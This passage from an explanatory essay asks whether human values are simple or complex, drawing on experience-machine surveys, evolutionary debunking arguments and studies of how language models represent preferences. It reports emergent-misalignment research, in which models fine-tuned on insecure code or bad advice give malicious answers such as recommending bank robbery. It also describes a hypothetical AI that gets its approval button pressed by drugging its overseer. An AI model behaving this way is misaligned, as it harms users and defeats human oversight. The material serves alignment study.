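Dai replied that this makes every set of values complex, including those of a machine that maximises pleasure, so it does not show that human values are more complex than the machine's. A precise theory of pleasure might be long without containing anything like love or adventure. He also suggested that someone with no intuition about a choice may simply be indifferent. The participant who had raised these choices noted that utilitarians had made little progress on them in sixty years. Dai thought utilitarians had little reason to try, because until recently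 nobody needed a theory precise enough to program.

### The experience machine

In 1974, Robert Nozick proposed a well-known test of whether pleasure is all that people want. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know that you were in the machine. If you wanted only pleasure, you should connect to it if it would give you more pleasure than real life. Nozick thought most people would refuse.

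Surveys mostly support Nozick's claim that people would not connect to the experience machine. In Dan Weijers's experiments for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), only 16 per cent of the 79 people who read Nozick's original version would connect, according to Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). In Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), 71 per cent of people who read a shorter version refused. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter, and 13 per cent said they would.

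But people may refuse the machine for reasons that have little to do with valuing reality. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along, and to choose whether to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for three versions of the question:

| What the students learned about their real life | Wanted to leave the machine |
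|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people mainly want to keep the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias. It would explain why most people who start outside the experience machine choose to stay out, while about half of those who start inside choose to stay in.

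The version with no details is the fairest comparison with Nozick's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13 per cent as the result of reversing the question, but that figure comes from the prison version, where even someone who valued reality highly might prefer to stay. The study was also small. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports 24 students per version, so each student accounts for about four percentage points. He adds that the students might have wanted to stay because they would lose everyone they knew if they left.

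Weijers had tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55 per cent of the 82 people asked said the stranger should choose the machine. Weijers reached this version in three steps. Removing distracting features from Nozick's story increased support for the machine by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last step directly targeted status quo bias, and it accounts for less than a third of the total increase. Asking about a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to the way things are, in which case the bias accounts for more than half of the increase.

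Weijers and De Brigard were mainly objecting to philosophers who use the machine to refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. The same results have different implications for the separate question of whether pleasure is people's only end. The story makes life in the machine far more enjoyable, so almost everyone should choose it for Boris if they think only pleasure matters, but about 45 per cent chose reality.

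Some people who refuse the experience machine may not have accepted the terms of the story. In Weijers's test of the original version, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk that the machine would break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Guido Löhr found the same mistake in 46 per cent of philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of non-philosophers who did.

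Rowland changed the story about Boris so that he would be equally happy in either life. This time, 73 of 81 people said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. People who cared only about pleasure would have no reason to prefer either life, so they should have split about evenly. Only one of the 73 who favored reality said the choice made no difference.

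Rowland thinks that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. This would explain why most people choose reality when they give up no pleasure by doing so, and why many fewer do when the machine offers much more pleasure. It also fits De Brigard's results, in which far more students wanted to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for one in prison.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, criticise arguments that compare two lives with identical experiences. When choosing the real life means giving up no pleasure, even a person who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

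People may value the company of real people more than reality in general. In a newer survey by Weijers, 42 per cent of 140 people thought it would be best for them to enter an experience machine permanently. Among another 101 people, who were asked to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68 per cent thought so. Weijers infers that reality loses about half its value without those relationships. But anyone who stayed outside in the second version would also be lonely, so even a person who wanted only pleasure would have a stronger reason to enter.

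In Hindriks and Douven's study, the share of people who accepted the offer rose from 29 to 53 per cent when a pill replaced the experience machine. The pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. Some people may be more comfortable with pills than with tanks and electrodes, while others may mind being deceived about the world more than they mind unearned pleasure.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, restates the case for status quo bias, adds that people may be avoiding risk, and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. However, real people control most of the other characters in Second Life, so someone who makes a close friend there has a real friend, which Nozick's machine could not give her.

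People may also refuse Soares's offer partly out of status quo bias, which a similar reversal could test. If you learned that a surgeon removed your enjoyment of art years ago and that you had more children as a result, would you want the enjoyment back, even if it meant fewer future descendants? If so, you aren't refusing the offer just because you are attached to the way you are now.

### Could the love of reality be a habit?

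A hedonist can accept these results and still say that pleasure explains them. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people come to desire things because those things have brought them pleasure. A child who checks whether the ice is thick enough avoids the pain of falling through it, so she learns to care about what is real. On this account, the preference for reality is a heuristic for pleasure, and people misapply it to a machine in which false beliefs do no harm.

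This may be how the preference develops, but it doesn't follow that people want reality for the sake of pleasure. Silverstein's account describes how a desire forms, much as shard theory describes how a love of the piano could grow out of a grandfather's hugs. If someone understands that the machine would give her more pleasure and still refuses it, she is not using reality as a means to pleasure. Silverstein's defenders could say that an unconscious desire for pleasure moves her, but they would need evidence of that desire besides the theory itself.

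John Stuart Mill described this change from means to end in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that people want it for what it buys. Many then come to want it for itself, and may care more about having it than spending it. Mill thought the same happens with fame, power and virtue. He still held that happiness is the only end, because he counted these things as parts of a person's happiness once she wants them for themselves.

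Mill's theory therefore has a single end in name only, because calling a list of goods "happiness" does not make the list shorter. If happiness for one woman consists partly of music, honesty and her sister's company, anyone who wanted to make her happy would need to know all of this.

R. M. Hare came closer to treating moral values as heuristics. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of thought. In everyday life, people rely on simple principles, such as keeping promises and looking after their own children. They do so because they lack the time and information to work out the consequences of every act, and because they are tempted to reason in their own favour. In calmer moments, they can ask which principles would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could judge each case directly and would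 need no principles.

Hare wanted people to feel strongly about their principles, so that they would be reluctant to break a promise even when breaking it looked useful. His heuristics would then feel like ends much of the time, and people are supposed to be able to tell the two apart by reflecting. Suppose a woman promised a dying friend that she would visit his grave every year, and nobody will ever know whether she does. If she agrees on reflection that the visits matter only because keeping promises is generally a useful habit, Hare has described her correctly. If she still thinks she owes her friend the visits, keeping the promise is an end for her.

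Even if Hare were right about everyone, his single objective would be less simple than it sounds. "Satisfy people's preferences" is a short instruction because it refers to the preferences without listing them. If people want the many things on Frankena's list, the archangel has to know about all of them to carry out the instruction.

### Does evolution discredit some values and spare others?

Some philosophers think a value's origin can show whether we ought to keep it. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, sets out the argument, which Sharon Street made influential. According to this argument, natural selection favoured moral judgements that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those judgements were true. It would therefore be a huge coincidence if our evolved judgements matched any moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks.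 Street's argument threatens all our moral beliefs, assuming they are about such truths.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept this argument for most common moral beliefs, including the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. But they exempt universal benevolence, the principle that we have a reason to maximise the well-being of all sentient beings impartially. They think people must have reached this principle by reasoning, because natural selection would hardly favour caring about distant strangers as much as about one's own children. If they are right, a reflective person might discard most of her moral values as products of evolution and keep one simple principle, which is the kind of simplification Dai had in mind.

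Guy Kahane replied that the argument discredits more than it is meant to. Impartial benevolence requires us to reduce everyone's suffering equally, but it gives us a reason to act only if suffering is bad. The belief that suffering is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that didn't mind injury left fewer descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, then this belief is discredited too, and impartial benevolence no longer gives us a reason to act. If the belief that suffering is bad can be defended, a similar defence might work for the belief that we owe more to our own children.

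A utilitarian could answer that we know suffering is bad from feeling it, but that we have no such direct experience of duties to our children. Many parents would disagree with the second claim, and might say that the importance of their own child is as vivid to them as physical pain.

Cofnas raises a different objection. He argues that every evolutionary explanation of a moral belief is speculative. If such explanations are too weak to discredit any moral belief, they discredit neither duties to family nor universal benevolence. If they are strong enough, de Lazari-Radek and Singer have to show that nobody could construct one for universal benevolence, and Cofnas offers one. He thinks such explanations do discredit moral beliefs, because they account for those beliefs without needing independent moral truths.

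Cofnas also gives a reason to doubt that moral rules simply copy evolved instincts. The incest taboo forbids everyone from having sex with siblings, but the instinct Westermarck described only makes people averse to sex with their own childhood companions. Cofnas concludes that the instinct cannot explain the taboo by itself. In his account, powerful groups enforced rules they thought served their interests, and evolved desires influenced the rules mostly by shaping what those groups wanted.

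### What a value's origin can and cannot tell us

Street's argument applies to beliefs that are supposed to match some independent truth, and a mother's love for her daughter isn't such a belief. Learning how natural selection produced that love gives her no reason to doubt that she loves her daughter. It may discredit her belief that her daughter matters more than other children from an impartial point of view, but she can give up that belief and love her daughter as much as before.

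Two people can also come to want something in the same way but differ in whether they want it as an end. Imagine brothers who began to save money during a poor childhood, because savings kept the family fed. Both are now rich and still save. One is relieved when his wife convinces him that they have enough, and he starts to spend. The other understands that he has enough too, but he keeps saving and would not want to lose the urge. Money is a means for the first brother, but it seems to have become an end for the second.

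Ruth Millikan and other philosophers hold that what a mental state is about depends partly on what natural selection or learning selected it to do. A defender of the heuristics reading might conclude that every human desire is really a desire for fitness, since each one spread by increasing fitness. But then thirst and loneliness would be desires for the same thing, which wouldn't explain why a thirsty man looks for water and a lonely one looks for company. To explain this, the theory has to give each desire a narrower object, such as water or company, and these are the kinds of things that the ends reading counts as ends.

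Learning where a value came from can change whether a person endorses it, even if the value did not depend on a mistaken belief. A man who learns that his distrust of foreigners may be left over from ancient conflicts between groups might want to be rid of it, because it goes against his wish to treat people fairly. He could hear much the same explanation of his loyalty to his friends and still be glad to be loyal.

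## How compactly AI models represent human preferences

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from text that includes a huge number of human judgements about what is good, fair or kind. Developers then train the models further on people's choices between answers. If those choices depend on only a few underlying qualities, a model should need only a few internal quantities to predict them. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that researchers have found roughly this, and cites two studies from 2025.

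### Components of preference

Principal component analysis summarises data in which each item has many measurements. It finds the direction along which the items vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first few directions, called components, capture most of the variation, a few numbers describe each item almost as well as the full set of measurements.

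In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 550,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In each pair, a person or another AI model had marked one answer as better. A language model represents each answer as a list of numbers, 2,048 in the smaller of their two main models (Gemma-2B) and 4,096 in the larger (Llama3-8B). The researchers subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's list, then looked for components in the differences. Each component can be used to score new answers.

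In the smaller model, the first component alone predicted 73.5 per cent of choices on a general benchmark, about the same as a scoring rule trained to predict them (73.3 per cent). Later components did better on particular qualities. One was right in 96 per cent of comparisons about humour, compared with 69 per cent for the trained rule. It was the best of 100 components, but luck can't explain this result, since the best of 100 random guessers on 80 questions would typically get about 64 per cent.

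Luo and colleagues also mixed the components to suit new preferences. With five examples of each preference, mixing raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 71 to 90 per cent. Using more than about 100 scoring rules brought no further improvement, which suggests that choices between chatbot answers depend on tens of dimensions rather than thousands.

This is weaker evidence for compactness than it may seem. In the smaller model, mixing random directions reached 85 per cent, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the principal ones. In the larger model, random directions helped less or not at all. Luo and colleagues also don't report what share of the variance the first components cover, and that share would be hard to interpret anyway, because two answers can differ greatly in length or subject without anyone preferring one for that reason. The preferences they tested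 were for qualities such as humour, storytelling and scientific rigour, and the data included no choices like one between a career and a friend.

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Using 80 pairs of answers that people had rated, Chaudhury copied activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from the later version into the earlier one, one layer at a time, and measured how much this shifted the earlier version toward the answer people preferred. The middle layers had the largest effect. Copying just four principal components of one middle layer worked as well as copying the whole layer.

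The paper gives two figures for the share of variance the four components cover and doesn't reconcile them. The text gives about 15 per cent, but a table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. If 15 per cent is right, a small part of the layer's activity accounts for the whole effect of the training, which would be striking. If the components cover nearly 99 per cent, the result is unsurprising because copying them is almost the same as copying the layer.

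### Training on bad examples

Researchers have found more evidence by making models behave badly. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not occur when the code was secure, or when the training data presented insecure code as educational.

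If a model had a separate rule for each kind of conduct, training it on insecure code should mainly change its rule about code. A much broader change suggests that the rules have something in common.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. They then broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million patterns and searched for those that controlled the misconduct. Strengthening the most important one made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" pattern because it is most active in text where morally questionable characters are speaking.

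Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice developed very similar internal directions for misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A commenter on the bottleneck essay concluded from such results that a model's understanding of morality depends on an extremely small part of its activity.

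Wang and colleagues' own results are less simple, because they identified ten patterns that strongly affected misalignment, and different patterns led to different kinds of misconduct. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a pattern related to sarcasm could produce such errors.

### Newer replications and failures

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts as well as shared directions. They trained three copies of a model with three billion parameters (adjustable numbers), one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then ranked 368 attention heads, which are components that move information between words, by how strongly each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in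 all three copies. Restoring the original output of the top five heads reduced the share of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No change | Top five heads restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This supports a common mechanism, but the test used only nine prompts with 16 answers each. All three datasets also consisted of advice, and Li and colleagues' results show that this matters.

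Li and colleagues compared training on advice with training on insecure code. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, averaging −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its share of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. If all these models shared a single direction for evil, both removals should have reduced misalignment.

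They also found that the damage spreads unevenly, with the worst answers coming on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before the harmful training predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores across its later answers to different questions.

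*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested whether pushing a misaligned model's activations in a single direction, towards honesty, could repair the model. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers 40.7 per cent of the time. Steering raised its score on an honesty test above its level before the harmful training, but it still gave misaligned answers 21 to 24 per cent of the time. This suggests that honesty and the rest of good conduct are partly separate.

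Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred correct examples, as if a single internal variable controlled it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on this interpretation. In its experiments, a similarly quick recovery came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers removed that difference, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. The paper also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment.

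The broadest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), trained eight models on 13 datasets each and scored eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The overall rate of misaligned answers, the usual measure, left 40.5 per cent of the variation in these scores unexplained. It tracked hostility to humans well but deception poorly. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because the training method could not alter much of its unusual architecture.

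A single overall rate of bad conduct therefore explains more than half of the differences between these models, and explaining the rest takes more dimensions. The true first component might explain more than this rate does, because the rate came from only eight questions. With 56 questions, the unexplained share fell to 35.8 per cent.

### One direction for "elephant"

A reader of the bottleneck essay objects that even if a model judged all human conduct along ten directions, those directions would not give human values a short description. Models probably also have only one or a few directions for "elephant". In Llama3-8B, a direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes about 4 kilobytes at 8 bits each. An alien who had never heard of elephants would learn nothing about trunks or herds from this list, because it is useful only inside a network that has already learned what elephants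 are.

The objection is easier to state with two kinds of description length. Let V be human preferences and W the model's weights, the parameters that store what it has learned. Apart from a small overhead,

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V | W)

where K(V | W) is the length of the shortest description of the preferences for someone who already has the weights. If a model needs only a few directions, K(V | W) is small. The complexity argument is about K(V), which also has to cover everything the directions rely on.

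The commenter who had drawn the conclusion about morality accepted much of this, but replied that the weights have a limited size too. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up

8 billion × 8 bits = 64 billion bits = 8 gigabytes

If an 8-gigabyte AI model represents goodness reasonably well, then 8 gigabytes is enough to store a reasonable approximation of goodness. That is about ten times as much data as the human genome can hold, and enough for more than a billion words of plain text.

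The real figure should be lower, because the same weights also store French grammar and the boiling point of water. The commenter wants to know what fraction of the weights deals with goodness. That fraction would be hard to separate from the rest, because understanding why it is wrong to leave a child in a hot car requires knowledge of children, cars and heat.

Smaller models give smaller upper limits, but they represent preferences less accurately. Gemma-2B would need about 2 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. In Luo and colleagues' tests, its trained scoring rule predicted 73 per cent of benchmark choices, compared with 86 per cent for Llama3-8B. Each limit applies only to what that model has learned, and the choices it gets wrong may include some that people care about most. The reply therefore shows that a rough account of human values need not be astronomically long, though it could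 still be far too long for anyone to write by hand.

### A test with pairwise comparisons

The bottleneck essay proposes a test that does not require looking inside a model. Researchers would ask people to choose between many pairs of options, use some of the choices to predict the others, and measure how accuracy improves as they use more. According to the essay, accuracy should level off at around 150 comparisons if the choices depend on about ten dimensions, but keep improving for much longer if they depend on a thousand.

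Luo and colleagues did something similar, and on one benchmark accuracy levelled off after about 15 examples. But those examples represented types of task, such as safety or reasoning, rather than individual people's values. The researchers had also already extracted the components from 550,000 comparisons, so they needed the 15 examples only to determine how to mix them.

People don't always make the same choice twice, so the accuracy of the predictions in the proposed test would need to be compared with how consistently people repeat their own choices. If a woman repeats hers 90 per cent of the time and the predictions level off at 88 per cent accuracy, a few dimensions would capture nearly everything that is predictable about her choices, whereas at 70 per cent the method would be missing much of what she cares about. The result would also depend on which choices the test covers. Someone's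 choices between restaurants might depend on price, taste and distance, which would reveal little about how she would choose between her job and her sick father.

### Many ends along one dimension

Even if the test found a single dimension, people could still have many ends. Suppose a woman values health, safety, friendship, freedom, knowledge and beauty, each for its own sake. In the lives she compares, these goods tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.6 between any two. The first principal component of the six then covers

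(1 + 5 × 0.6) / 6 = 2/3

of the variance. One score would predict most of her choices, although she has six ends. The difference would appear only when the goods conflict, much as researchers could not tell the CoinRun agent's goal until they moved the coin.

If a model represented human preferences along a single dimension, that dimension could be pleasure, status or social approval rather than fitness. A model trained on people's ratings of answers seems most likely to learn what people approve of. Finding many dimensions would not rule out fitness as the underlying objective, because people could have many separate heuristics for it.

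To look for fitness itself, researchers would need cases where it conflicts with the other things people value. For example, they could check whether a man who donates to every sperm bank scores higher than a devoted adoptive father along a model's leading direction. None of these studies made such a comparison. Even if the donor scored higher, this would show only that the number of descendants helps to predict people's judgements, not that people value the other things for the sake of having descendants.

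## What each reading implies for the argument that complex values make alignment hard

Even if researchers found out exactly what people value, from biology, surveys or the internals of a language model, developers would still have to get an AI system to act on those values. Whether the complexity argument shows that this will be hard depends partly on which reading of human values is right, but less than people on either side often assume.

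### The argument in four premises

In 2007, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about a machine that makes any event happen if the user can describe it. A man whose mother can't get out of a burning building asks the machine to move her far from the building's centre. A gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. He could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be unhurt, but each new condition still allows other disasters. The story is only about how much information it takes to describe what the man wants, and there is no AI in it.

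We can set out the complexity argument in four premises:

1. Human values take a lot of information to describe, and no short rule captures them.
2. Unless developers deliberately steer an AI system towards those particular values, it will almost certainly end up with different ones.
3. Developers don't know how to steer a system's goals that precisely.
4. A very powerful system whose values differed even slightly from human values would probably bring about a future that people would consider terrible.

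If all four premises are true, building a very powerful system will probably go badly unless developers first learn to steer its goals much better. The last is known as value fragility, which Joe Carlsmith defines as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to very different futures when powerful agents optimise hard for them.

The argument depends less on complexity than its name suggests, because a system would be very unlikely to get human values by luck even if they were extremely simple. If a system's values were set at random, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of getting one particular set of values n bits long would be at most 2⁻ⁿ. For 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, this is less than one in 10³⁰.

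Complexity matters in practice when developers have partial control over a system's goals. If they could reliably set 1,000 bits of those goals, they could give the system values that take 500 bits to describe, but not values that take a million. If they had no control, they couldn't give it either set of values.

### If the underlying objective is fitness

The heuristics reading seems to refute the first premise, since "maximise inclusive fitness" is a short rule. But hardly anyone wants an AI system to follow that rule, as most people's reactions to Soares's offer suggest. If developers measured fitness by counting copies of human genes, the system might score highest by filling tanks with human cells.

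The developers would have to define "organism" and "child" to rule out the tanks, so the rule is also longer than it looks. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about driving. They suggest that a driver's true reward function may be her personal happiness. That is easy to state in English, but a learning program can't use it until someone defines happiness in terms of the situations the program encounters.

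Natural selection also failed to make people want fitness, even though it always favoured fitness. The economic models attribute part of this failure to facts animals couldn't know. An AI system trained on biology textbooks would know many of those facts, so the failure is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. The CoinRun agents are more direct evidence, because they often failed to learn a goal as simple as "get the coin".

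A simple objective would be more useful if people endorsed it. Someone who decided on reflection that only pleasure matters could ask developers to build a system that maximised pleasure. The developers would still need to define pleasure and make the system pursue it.

Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes telling AI systems that "human values" means the preferences people have as evolved adaptations, such as a liking for flowers, parks, truth and honesty, together with the compromises that let people live in groups. He doesn't propose that the systems maximise anyone's fitness. Systems already nearly aligned would work out the details through research in evolutionary psychology, which he admits is far from a mature field.

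Like Hare's "satisfy people's preferences," this definition is short because it refers to people's preferences without listing them. The systems would still have to find the missing information, but the definition specifies where to look. Dearnaley thinks evolved preferences clearly forbid killing everyone but leave open much of the balance between individual rights and group cohesion.

The proposal has more trouble with preferences that no longer serve their evolved function. Dearnaley expects the systems to ask what to do about the taste for sugar and fat. They could respect it, respect the tastes people would have if they had evolved in today's environment, or develop better drugs to control appetite. He accepts that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this. He falls back on something close to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people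 would want if they knew more and thought faster. Dearnaley considers Yudkowsky's proposal too vague and had offered his own definition to replace it.

One of Dearnaley's readers objects that evolved motives include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, so a system that copied them could be dangerous. Dearnaley answers that he means only the moral intuitions that the great majority of people share, and that an aligned system would not value its own survival for its own sake. But nearly everyone may also favor their own group, in which case requiring that intuitions be widely shared would not by itself exclude that preference.

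His definition also fits learned values poorly. If a woman's love of the piano grew out of her grandfather's hugs, a complete list of human adaptations might include the pleasure of a hug but not her love of the piano. A system that relied on this list would have to learn about that love from her.

### If people have many ends

On the ends reading, a theory of where values came from can't replace information about the values themselves. This information has to come from what people say, write and choose. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already made much of it available.

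Barnett imagines a function that takes a description of the world and returns a number for how good that world would be. If people could inspect and rely on this function, developers would only have to make an AI system care about the output of one program, instead of a long list of separate things, and they could easily specify which program they mean. Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was real progress towards such a function. One reader, in a summary Barnett largely accepted, put the model's understanding of human values at about the 85th percentile of people.

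It also matters when AI systems begin to understand human values. If they had begun only once they were capable enough to overpower people, developers could not have used that understanding to make them safe. GPT-4 understood human values fairly well while it was still much too weak to overpower people.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that he had never claimed a very capable AI would fail to understand or predict human values. His point was about how much information the AI's goals must contain. An AI could understand human values without sharing them, just as a con man may know exactly what his victim values and use that knowledge to rob her.

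He also argued that developers can't simply connect a system to the right function, because the function needs some physical form. Suppose a person presses a button whenever she approves of what the system has done. A capable system that experimented with the button would find that it could also get the button pressed by drugging her or building a robot to press it. These might all be equally good ways to get what its training had rewarded.

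Barnett answered that he had never accused Yudkowsky of predicting that AI would misunderstand people. He claimed only that specifying what we want had become easier, which could be true even if making a system want it remained hard. He is also more hopeful about supervision, because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it and people can use other AI tools to help check a system's behaviour.

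Another participant in the debate defended Yudkowsky's position with an example about growing meat from cells. A biologist learns exactly which 500 gene variants a cell needs to produce good meat in a vat, but she can't edit genes, so her cells stay the same despite this knowledge. Others replied that AI developers are no longer in her position, because they have several plausible ways to use a system's own understanding of human values to direct its behaviour. The experiments on emergent misalignment partly support this reply, since researchers could change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, though this often did not fully correct it.

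Using a language model's judgements as the target is also a problem, even if the model is usually right. Suppose it badly overrates one situation in a million. A system choosing among ten ordinary options would almost never encounter such a mistake, but a system that searched a billion situations for the highest rating would encounter about a thousand, and might well choose one. A system that is better at searching therefore needs more accurate ratings.

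### If simple rewards and experience produce values

On the learned-ends reading, developers might not have to describe human values at all. They could write a simple reward function, give the system suitable experience, and let it develop human-like values roughly as a child does.

Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose are optimistic about shaping a system's motives in this way. They argue that the brain's reward circuits reliably give people empathy for their friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. The circuits do this with signals that are easy to trick and simple enough for the genome to encode, so similarly simple rewards might align AI systems that are about as capable as people. Developers also have more control than these circuits do, because they choose the training data, can read and adjust every number in the network, and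 can repeat the training if they dislike the result.

Pope and Belrose add that human values can't be extremely complicated, because children have to learn them within a few years. This is a good argument about values that nearly everyone in a society shares, but it is less convincing for values that differ from person to person, such as love for a particular friend, which nobody else has to learn.

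Byrnes agrees that the innate rewards are fairly simple, but he concludes that anyone who plans to build a brain-like system has to get the reward function right. Reversing AlphaZero's reward would change all its preferences, and he expects that a newborn with a different innate reward function would likewise grow into an adult with very different values. He asks the optimists to write down the reward function they would use.

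Neuroscientists don't yet know the human reward function in enough detail for anyone to copy it. If it takes thousands of lines of pseudocode, as Byrnes estimates for the hypothalamus, developers are unlikely to find it by trial and error, because they would have to train a system with each candidate before they could see what it came to value.

A commenter who shares Pope and Belrose's optimism objects that reversing the sign of a reward is an extreme change, and that minds may tolerate smaller ones. Human differences give both sides some support. People vary in how strongly they respond to novelty, danger and company, yet most come to care about their families and friends. But psychopathic traits suggest that some innate differences can matter a great deal even when they are much smaller than a reversed sign. The commenter thinks a person with such traits could have developed better values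 if someone had fully controlled everything he learned from. Parents have never had that much control, so their failures don't refute this, but nobody has shown that it would work.

An AI system's experience would also differ from a child's. A language model reads about millions of childhoods, but it never depends on a parent or shares a room with a brother. If human values depend on such experiences, developers might have to simulate them, or find out whether reading about them has the same effect.

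### Does AI training resemble evolution?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat human evolution as a warning about AI training. Natural selection favoured one simple quantity, genetic fitness, for a very long time, yet it produced people who invented contraception. Training an AI system on a simple target might similarly produce a system that pursues a different goal. Developers might not notice until the system became capable enough to find options it lacked during training.

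Pope objects that natural selection shaped brains only indirectly, by selecting the reward circuits and learning rules that each brain then used to learn during a person's lifetime. AI training adjusts the network itself, so he thinks it is more like childhood learning than evolution. Children often come to care about the people and activities that rewarded them. Natural selection also had no overseer to intervene when people started using contraception, whereas developers can change a system's training as soon as they notice a problem.

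Byrnes also prefers to compare AI training to learning during a human lifetime, but he is still not optimistic about alignment. Humans learn with a reward function that natural selection supplied, whereas developers have to write one for an AI system, and most of the reward functions they could write would not lead to human values.

Dearnaley has another reason to distrust the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can't maintain an organism that devotes itself to an unrelated species and disregards its own interests, because others would outbreed it, but developers can reward this behaviour in training. One of his readers suggests that breeding domestic animals is a closer comparison, since breeders choose the traits they want.

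Experiments on trained agents can answer part of this question without any analogy. The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal through ordinary training, so this failure is not unique to natural selection. Researchers later made the failure less common, which supports Pope's point that developers can intervene. They could do so because they already knew the right goal and could generate levels that tested for it.

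This table compares what the readings require of developers, with separate rows for fitness and for Dearnaley's version of the heuristics reading:

| Target | What developers must specify | Where the information comes from | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Inclusive fitness, including what counts as an organism and a child | Biology | The system learns a substitute for fitness, or it does maximise fitness and people hate the result |
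| Evolved preferences | Which preferences count as human adaptations | Research on how human motives evolved | The system copies motives that misfire or harm outsiders, and misses what people learned |
| Many ends | The ends and how much each matters | What people say, write and choose | The system misses an end, or understands all of them and wants something else |
| Learned ends | A reward function, a way of learning and suitable experience | Neuroscience and records of human lives | A mistake in the rewards or the experience leads to unfamiliar values |

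### How many examples would a system need?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI systems could learn human values only if a few dimensions capture them, and supports this with a formula from Abbeel and Ng for the number of demonstrations a learner needs.

In Abbeel and Ng's setting, a learner watches an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features. For a driver, the features might include whether she has just hit another car and which lane she is in. The learner doesn't know the weights, but it doesn't need them. If it hits other cars as often as the expert and spends as much time in each lane, it gets the same total reward whatever the weights are. It therefore needs only enough demonstrations, m, to estimate the expert's average for each feature. Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to have

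m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

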